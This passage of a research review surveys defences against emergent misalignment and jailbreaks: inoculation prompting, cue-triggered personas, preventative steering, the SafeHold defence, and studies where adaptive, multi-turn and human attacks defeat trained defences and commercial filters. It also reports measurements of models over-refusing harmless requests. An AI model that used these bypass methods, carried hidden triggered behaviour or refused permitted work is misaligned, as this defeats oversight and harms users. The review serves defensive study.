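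A simplified calculation shows why it might work. Suppose a model must choose between an evil answer and a decent one, and the training data contain the evil one. If the model gives the evil answer a probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and the push on the log-odds of that answer has size

$$\left|\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z}\right| = 1-p, \qquad z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Without the instruction, $p$ might be 0.01, so the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises $p$ to 0.60, the push falls to 0.40. The model then has less to learn, and some of what it learns may apply only when the instruction is present.

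Tan and colleagues first tried this on harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to always speak Spanish. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. The evil-assistant instruction then greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, cheating on tasks and unusual tastes. The models trained on insecure code still wrote it when asked for code. An instruction of similar length and wording that did not mention flaws in the code did not reduce the misalignment, so the instruction's meaning matters.

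#### Instructions that bring the trait back

Inoculation can leave the trait in the model, where a cue can still trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 harmless answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. When a question contained that instruction, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time.

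The researchers then trained ten models with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without that instruction, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With it, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models for which the method had worked. An instruction to never adopt unexpected characters also led the models to call themselves Hitler at a substantial rate. The rates varied greatly between training runs, and a differently worded inoculation left far fewer triggers.

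*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) helps explain why such different instructions work. The more closely a new prompt's activations resembled those for the inoculation prompt, the more strongly the new prompt revived the trait. An instruction and its negation are about the same subject and share most of their words, so they may produce similar activations.

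Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning for its production models, where the model trains on answers it has written itself. Using the model's own answers seems to help, but not reliably. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under an inoculation prompt, then tested it with the same prompt. In the test, 11.6% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. Training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B in a similar test.

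### Preventative steering

Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed a version of this idea in *Persona Vectors* (2025) that works on the activations. A persona vector $v$ is a model's average activation over answers that show a trait, minus its average over answers that show the opposite. During fine-tuning, preventative steering replaces the activation $h$ at one layer with

$$\tilde h = h + \epsilon v$$

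where $\epsilon$ sets the strength. After training, the developer removes the vector. Adding evil in order to prevent evil sounds backwards, but a sum shows the reasoning. Suppose imitating the training answers requires an activation of 3 along the evil direction, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training would raise it to 3. If the added vector already supplies 5, the weights have to contribute −2 to reach the same total, and the model stays at −2 when the vector is gone.

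In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on openly evil answers to ordinary questions. The model's position along the evil direction rose by 5.7 with no defence and by 2.2 with inoculation, but fell by 7.0 with steering. An automated judge then scored how evil the models' answers were, from 0 to 100.

| Training answers | No defence | Inoculation | Preventative steering |
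|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately evil | 34.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Very evil | 91.7 | 31.6 | 33.3 |

These answers were evil throughout, so the experiment tests whether a model learns a trait that is obvious in its training data, not whether a narrow fault spreads to other behavior. The steered model still scored 33.3 even though its activations had moved away from the evil direction, so it must have learned part of the trait in some other way.

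Grant and colleagues also intervened on the training signal, without steering. In a shorter run on evil answers, the undefended model scored 90.0. When they forced the signal to push away from the evil direction at every layer, the score was 0.5. But when they only deleted the part of the signal along that direction, the score was 89.6. Removing directions from the weight updates had a similar result in the persona-subspace experiment. Removing the direction most directly tied to a trait does not seem to stop a model from learning the trait.

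Stronger settings of either defence nearly eliminated the trait, but they also stopped the model from learning harmless habits in the same data. To measure this side effect, the researchers put all the evil answers in capital letters. At the strengths used in the table, the defended models wrote about half of their text in capitals, compared with 99.4% for the undefended model.

Whether steering or inoculation works better depends on the model. When a model was already very evil before the defended training began, steering left its score 61 points lower than undefended training did, and inoculation less than one point lower. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, inoculation left a score of 0.9 and steering left 55.8. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering reduced the score for making things up only from 99.3 to 86.0.

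Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found further limits to both methods. In reinforcement learning, steering toward evil could stop a model from learning its task. Inoculation worked well in a model with 32 billion weights but less well in one with 7 billion. Both methods made models worse at learning the narrow behaviour in the data, whereas Tan and colleagues had found no such loss. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models might object, since some customers have good reasons to train on unusual answers.

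### Refusing while training on harm

Customers may also submit harmful answers on purpose. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this threat in models that write code. The company controls the training procedure, but the customer chooses the data, which may consist entirely of harmful requests with compliant answers.

With no defence, training on 300 harmful examples was enough to make Qwen2.5-Coder-7B answer more than 90% of requests for malicious code. General harmful instructions weakened the model's safety on coding requests more than either of two sets of harmful code did. A linear probe could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones afterwards, which fits the earlier evidence that the harm signal survives such training.

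Tian and colleagues sent 110 harmful requests to a model fine-tuned on harmful code. In 83 cases, the model began with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content anyway. Even among the 32 cases where its probability of opening with a refusal was above 90%, it did this in 22.

Their defence, SafeHold, therefore trains on whole refusals. Before training, the company chooses eight harmful requests and writes one refusal for all of them. Each update then reduces

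$$L = L_{\text{customer}} + 0.6\,L_{\text{first}} + L_{\text{refusal}}$$

The first term trains the model on the customer's answer, harmful or not. The second keeps the probabilities for the first token of the model's replies to the eight requests close to the original model's. The third raises the probability of every token in the written refusal. The table gives averages over five models with 3 to 8 billion weights. LiSA, the defence with the next-lowest attack success rate, alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data.

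| Training | Malicious code requests answered | Harmless XSTest requests refused | Programming tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 4.3% | 42.0% |
| Harmful answers, no defence | 95.1% | 59.0% | 38.2% |
| Harmful answers with LiSA | 47.4% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| Harmful answers with SafeHold | 23.1% | 2.7% | 48.4% |

Training on the whole refusal made a large difference. Models trained on only its first token, with the second term included, answered 61.7% of the malicious requests, compared with 43.3% for models trained on the whole refusal without the second term.

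Some of these figures are hard to explain. The undefended models refused 59% of harmless requests, even though they were trained only on compliant answers. It is also not clear why training on general harmful text and a fixed refusal should make models better at programming. Part of that gain may come from a change in how the models format their answers.

The results also depend on the weight of the refusal term. On DeepSeek-Coder, halving the weight raised the average success rate from 34.8% to 69.7%, and doubling it raised the rate to 59.2%. The chosen weight was the best of the three on all five models, but this comparison used the same tests as the main results, so those results may somewhat overstate the method's benefit.

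A second pass through the harmful data made SafeHold more effective, reducing the attack success rate from 36.3% to 23.1%. But each update contained eight refusals for every customer example, so the second pass also added much more refusal training, and the improvement is not evidence that the harmful answers helped. Tian and colleagues did not ask the questions used to detect emergent misalignment, and a model can refuse to write malware while giving terrible advice about money. They leave larger models, closed models and more varied harmful data to future work. The defence also requires control over training, so it cannot protect a model whose weights an attacker has downloaded.

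### What makes exposure helpful or damaging

The answer a model is trained to give has the clearest effect on whether training makes it worse. Training on insecure code or bad advice produces a very different model from training on secure code or good advice in response to the same requests. A harmful request in the training data is therefore not damaging in itself.

Framing affects when the bad behaviour appears, and often how much. A classroom request or an inoculation prompt gives the model a context to associate with the behaviour, much as a harmfulness tag does in pretraining. A user who writes something similar to an inoculation prompt could therefore trigger the behaviour.

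Reducing the share of harmful answers helps less than the usual tests suggest. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they asked for the answers as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when insecure code made up only 20% of the data. Even with a 5% share, some answers in that format were misaligned. The variety of harmful data also matters, since spreading a fixed amount of it over more subjects increased broad misalignment in the persona-subspace experiments.

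The choice of harmless data can matter more than the amount. Kaczér and colleagues found that mixing random harmless examples into the training data reduced emergent misalignment only moderately and made answers less coherent. The best method they compared was to mix in harmless answers to which an aligned model assigned high probability and misaligned models assigned low probability, leaving out refusals.

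A model can also be trained on harmless data after the harmful data. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment from insecure code with only 200 harmless examples. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and still found misaligned answers under the Python cue, but at a rate of 0.41%. For GPT-4o, later training removed much more of the misalignment under the cue than mixing in harmless data did.

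The effect of the training stage is the least certain. Toxic forum posts in pretraining made Li and colleagues' models easier to correct later, whereas harmful answers in fine-tuning come after most of that correction. But forum posts also differ from harmful answers because they are not presented as the assistant's own words. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved inoculation to a stage between pretraining and post-training, using an invented word as the cue, but related prompts still brought the misbehaviour back. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on the same harmful answers, in the same format, at different stages.

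## How far does the protection hold in use, and what does it cost?

Most success rates for adversarially trained models come from attacks that existed before the defence did. Real attackers can study a defence and try something it doesn't block. Tests that let attackers adapt in this way have found much less protection. The training also makes a model less useful to ordinary users when it causes the model to refuse harmless requests.

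### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences for language models. In each test, an attacker proposed prompts, saw how the defended model responded, and used the response to choose the next ones. The attacker was a search program, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, or a person. The researchers gave the attackers plenty of computing power and checked the successful attacks by hand. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most defences had found success rates near zero.

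Three of the defences work by training the model. Zou and colleagues had reported that one of them, circuit breakers, lowered average attack success to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B, but an adaptive attack on circuit breakers succeeded 100% of the time. The other two, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, protect against prompt injection, in which text that the model reads for its task, such as an email, contains an outsider's instructions. The attack on StruQ succeeded in every case the researchers tried. MetaSecAlign had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

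Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures to training on fixed attacks. They conclude from work on image classifiers that only searching for new attacks during training gives meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack the search covers. This doesn't explain the result for circuit breakers very well, because that method trains on harmful answers and needs no attacks. The 12 defences also did not include continuous adversarial training (CAT), latent adversarial training (LAT) or refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which all generate new perturbations to the model during training.

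*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested LAT and ReFAT on Llama 3 8B. One of its attacks searches randomly for a better prompt template, guided by the model's responses. The first three columns of the table use one set of harmful requests, and the last uses another.

| Training | Optimised suffix | Automated rewriting | Template search | Template search, second collection |
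|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 62.4% | 91.8% | 76.0% |
| Untargeted LAT | 2.5% | 39.0% | 85.5% | 77.0% |
| Targeted LAT | 0.0% | 11.3% | 12.9% | 67.0% |
| ReFAT | 0.0% | 23.9% | 88.1% | 65.0% |

Fresh perturbations during training do not guarantee protection either. On the first collection, optimised suffixes never worked against ReFAT, but the template search worked almost as well as on the original model. Targeted LAT resisted the template search on the first collection but mostly failed against it on the second.

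Attackers do even better when they know how the defence works, but they often succeed without knowing. One defence that Nasr and colleagues tested, MELON, runs the model a second time to detect injected instructions. Their search got past it 76% of the time without information about how it worked and 95% of the time with that information.

These results show that someone can break the defences, but not how much effort it takes, a question Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out. Even a thorough search for prompts that cause failures can miss some, because adversarial training can hide a planted backdoor without removing it, as researchers found in 2024.

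### People and longer conversations

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave experienced testers an ordinary chat window and up to 30 minutes for each of 240 harmful requests. Up to three people tried each request independently. A jailbreak counted as successful only if human reviewers and an automated judge both accepted it. The testers attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, including one with LAT, one with circuit breakers, and Cygnet, a proprietary model that also uses circuit breaking.

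The testers succeeded on 51.7%, 75.4% and 87.9% of requests against the three open models, where six automated attacks combined had succeeded on 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3%. They succeeded on 70.4% of requests against Cygnet, although its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks. The testers had less success with the circuit-breaker model than with Cygnet, so its rate must be 51.7%, and the rate for LAT was therefore at least 75.4%. A successful attack took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

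About 92% of the successful attacks took more than one turn of conversation. The comparison does not show how much the extra turns helped, because the automated attacks lacked human ingenuity as well as extra turns, and no tester was limited to a single turn. People also did better in later tests by Nasr and colleagues, which included an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. Because so many people were trying, this result is better evidence of what a determined crowd can do than of what a typical attacker can do.

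Developers could train on multi-turn attacks, but such training covers only the strategies in its examples. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, ask when training on single requests should protect a whole conversation. They derive the bound

$$R \;\le\; \big[\,1-\rho\,(1-e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta})\,\big]\,B + L$$

where $R$ is the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation with the trained model. To get $B$, they take the same conversations and add up the probabilities that the original model would give to unsafe tokens. Training covers a share $\rho$ of this total, meaning that it includes a request with the same harmful intent, and has made unsafe tokens at least $e^{\Delta}$ times less likely there. The term $\varepsilon$ allows for differences between a single request and a long conversation with the same intent, and $L$ is any new risk in situations that training does not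 cover.

Suppose training covers 80% of the risk and makes unsafe tokens 20 times less likely, so $\Delta$ is about 3. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the bound is about $0.31B + L$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1.5, which allows the unsafe probability to differ by a factor of about 4.5 between the request and the conversation, the bound is $B + L$ and does not guarantee any reduction. The researchers also point out that $B$ is not the original model's risk in its own conversations, so even a low bound does not prove that training made the model safer.

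One training method gives more weight to the words in a safe answer that lead up to a refusal. It identifies these words by comparing the original model with a copy whose refusal direction has been removed. On five open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, seven multi-turn attacks succeeded 28.98% of the time on average with this method, compared with 52.81% for earlier methods. The new method had the lowest attack success rate for every combination of model and attack. Scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most 1.23 points, but neither benchmark measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

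### Model size and computing power

If a developer can't prevent every attack, they can still try to make attacks require more computing power. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied how this depends on the model's size and on the computing power used by each side in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They worked mostly with classifiers, such as spam filters, built from language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. An attack succeeded if it made the classifier mislabel an input it had previously labelled correctly.

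Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, optimised suffixes succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion weights. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. Each round added 200 newly attacked examples to the training pool. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round used so much more computing power that they needed more in total.

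The protection carried over to a weaker suffix attack that the models had not trained on. When the attacker inserted the string slightly before the end of the text, the larger models kept most of their protection and the smaller ones gained less. None of the models, including the largest, reliably resisted the attack when the string came at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues also compared what the two sides have to spend. For a model of a given size, let $D$ be the computing power spent on adversarial training and $A$ the amount an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. On a logarithmic plot, the relationship was roughly a straight line, so

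$$A \propto D^{\,s}, \qquad s<1$$

If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would only double the compute an attacker needs. Attackers therefore had the advantage at every model size tested. The lines moved in the defender's favour as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence might eventually take less compute than attack. That is a long extrapolation from classifiers and one kind of attack. Their training also relied on the slow suffix search, and they say perturbing the hidden layers instead might change the slope.

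Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computation it takes to attack chat models that had ordinary post-training. The table shows the average number of arithmetic operations per request, in trillions, that an attacker needed to succeed on half of 200 harmful requests.

| Model | Optimised suffix | Automated rewriting | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
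| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

The suffix attack took 20 times as much compute on the largest model (7B) as on the smallest, but the template attack took only 2.8 times as much. Most of the 20-fold increase arises because the 7B model has 14 times as many weights, so each pass through it takes about 14 times as many operations. The suffix search ran for at most ten steps, compared with 500 in the standard version, so these figures may not apply to an attacker who runs the search for longer. An attacker can also choose the method that needs the least compute, which was the template attack at every model size.

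Later training can also weaken protection that a model already has. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open 8B model, after each stage of its post-training. Ready-made attack templates succeeded on 50% of requests within ten tries after supervised fine-tuning, and on 90% after preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. In another model, Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning aimed at safety lowered the success rate of automated rewriting attacks from 98% to 75% but raised that of optimised suffix attacks from 36% to 67%.

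### Refusing harmless requests

Besides XSTest, researchers measure over-refusal with OR-Bench, another collection of harmless requests that look dangerous. Yi and colleagues used 130 of its requests and counted both open refusals and evasive answers.

| Training of Llama 3 8B | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.3% |
| Refusal training | 18.6% |
| ReFAT | 29.2% |
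| Untargeted LAT | 37.2% |
| Targeted LAT | 44.6% |

All three forms of adversarial training made the model refuse far more of these requests. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a Llama 3 model with targeted LAT answered 99.8% of harmless requests, so the refusal rate depends heavily on which requests are used. Yu and colleagues found that ReFAT caused no more over-refusal than plain refusal training. That was also true of Mistral 7B here (45.7% and 49.2%), but not of Llama 3.

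A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, show that something close to this happens in tests with disguised text. They replaced letters in 100 harmful requests with look-alike characters, and did the same to 100 harmless requests on matching topics. Earlier tests of such attacks had mostly used only the harmful half. From the two refusal rates, they computed

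$$\text{harm gap} = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{harmless}}$$

The larger the gap, the more the model's refusals depend on whether a request is harmful.

| Model | Plain text: harmful / harmless refused | Gap | Disguised: harmful / harmless refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% / 10% | 82 points | 99% / 99% | 0 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% / 11% | 81 points | 91% / 30% | 61 points |
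| Tülu 3 8B | 95% / 16% | 79 points | 93% / 48% | 45 points |
| Mistral 7B | 38% / 1% | 37 points | 91% / 63% | 28 points |

Llama refused almost every disguised request, harmful or harmless, whereas Qwen still answered most of the harmless ones. A test with only disguised harmful requests would miss this difference and make Llama look slightly safer than Qwen. Mistral was also reacting mostly to the format, which made it seem much safer when the text was disguised.

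The prompts in these tests also tell the model that the text is encoded and ask it to work with that text. To separate the effect of these instructions from that of the characters, Zhang and colleagues sent the same instructions with ordinary text. The instructions caused the loss of the harm gap in two of the four models, and the characters caused it in a third. The size of the gap also depends on the type of disguise. With bold mathematical letters, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, a gap of 18 points instead of zero.

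These are ordinary chat models, but the same control would be useful for adversarially trained ones. Many of the training methods pair attacks with refusals and use mostly ordinary text without attacks for their helpful examples, so a model could learn to refuse anything that looks like an attack, much as R2D2 learned to refuse commands. XSTest and OR-Bench would miss this because their harmless requests are not disguised. Adding the attack's suffix or template to harmless requests would show whether a robust model responds to harm or only to the attack's format.

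#### Recalibrating requests that look harmful

Yi and colleagues tried to reduce over-refusal while keeping adversarial training. They first trained models much as in ReFAT, but weakened the refusal signal only in the dimensions where harmful and harmless requests differ most consistently. In their activation plots, harmless requests that look dangerous were close to ordinary harmless requests before this training, but moved part of the way toward harmful ones afterwards. This suggests that the training broadened the model's concept of harm as well as strengthening it.

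The second step corrects the activations while the model is in use. At each layer, a linear classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$ estimates the probability that a request is of the dangerous-looking kind. If the estimate is above a small threshold $P_0$, the algorithm replaces the activation $h$ with

$$\tilde h = h + \frac{\operatorname{logit}(P_0) - (w^{\top}h+b)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\;w, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(P_0)=\log\frac{P_0}{1-P_0}$$

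This is the smallest change that lowers the estimate to $P_0$. For instance, if the classifier's score $w^{\top}h+b$ is 2, the estimated probability is 88%. With $P_0$ set to 1%, the algorithm moves the activation along $w$ until the score is −4.6. The model then processes the request as if it looked harmless.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, original model | After adversarial training | With recalibration |
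|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0% | 52.3% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.5% | 83.1% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.1% | 48.5% | 33.1% |

Recalibration removed much of the added over-refusal, but all three models still refused at least twice as many harmless requests as they had originally. For Llama 3, the paper's main comparison gives 26.2% instead of 36.2%. If the higher figure is right, ReFAT without recalibration refused fewer harmless requests than the new method.

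The classifier learns only from harmless requests, some of which look dangerous, so a harmful request could trigger the same correction. This may have happened on Mistral, where recalibration raised the success rate of the template search from 10.7% to 26.4%. But on Llama 3 the rate fell from 67.9% to 13.8%, which is hard to explain, since the correction makes requests look more harmless.

### Attackers who can change the weights

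Anyone who downloads an open model can train its safeguards away instead of searching for prompts that bypass them. Chua and colleagues undid both circuit breakers and HARC by training on at most a few hundred harmful examples, and brief retraining restored more than half of the performance that Sheshadri and colleagues had removed by unlearning with LAT. O'Brien and colleagues found that protection from filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data lasts far longer. Some of these tests measure the return of harmful answers and others the return of knowledge, so they do not rank the methods on a single scale.

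People can recover unlearned knowledge from a model without changing its weights. Li, Han and colleagues applied an existing unlearning method to Llama 3 to remove potentially dangerous biology knowledge, then had testers spend 240 hours on 43 questions. Although the testers had no training in biosecurity, their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

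### Safeguards in deployed systems

Commercial developers can keep their weights private and add other safeguards. Howe and colleagues call adversarial training an industry standard, but expect leading developers to combine it with filters that check prompts and answers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes adversarial training as the basic defence against attack prompts but "not a silver bullet". It also lists LAT and training a model to prioritise the developer's instructions over the user's. It notes that nobody knows how to check whether a model is fully robust to text attacks, because finding the worst prompt is too hard.

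Attacks can also get past filters. Nasr and colleagues tested Google's Model Armor, a commercial filter, together with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their adaptive search got injected instructions past the filter more than 90% of the time. Success rates against three other filters ranged from 71% to more than 90%. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block much legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

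Large commercial models do not seem to be safe from multi-turn attacks either. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) describes an automated multi-turn attack on ten models from eight companies. The attack succeeded between 42% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, and 83.9% overall. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. These rates describe finished systems, so they do not show what effect adversarial training had. They are also hard to compare with other multi-turn results because studies differ in their harmful requests, limits on turns, judges and rules for when an attack stops (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).
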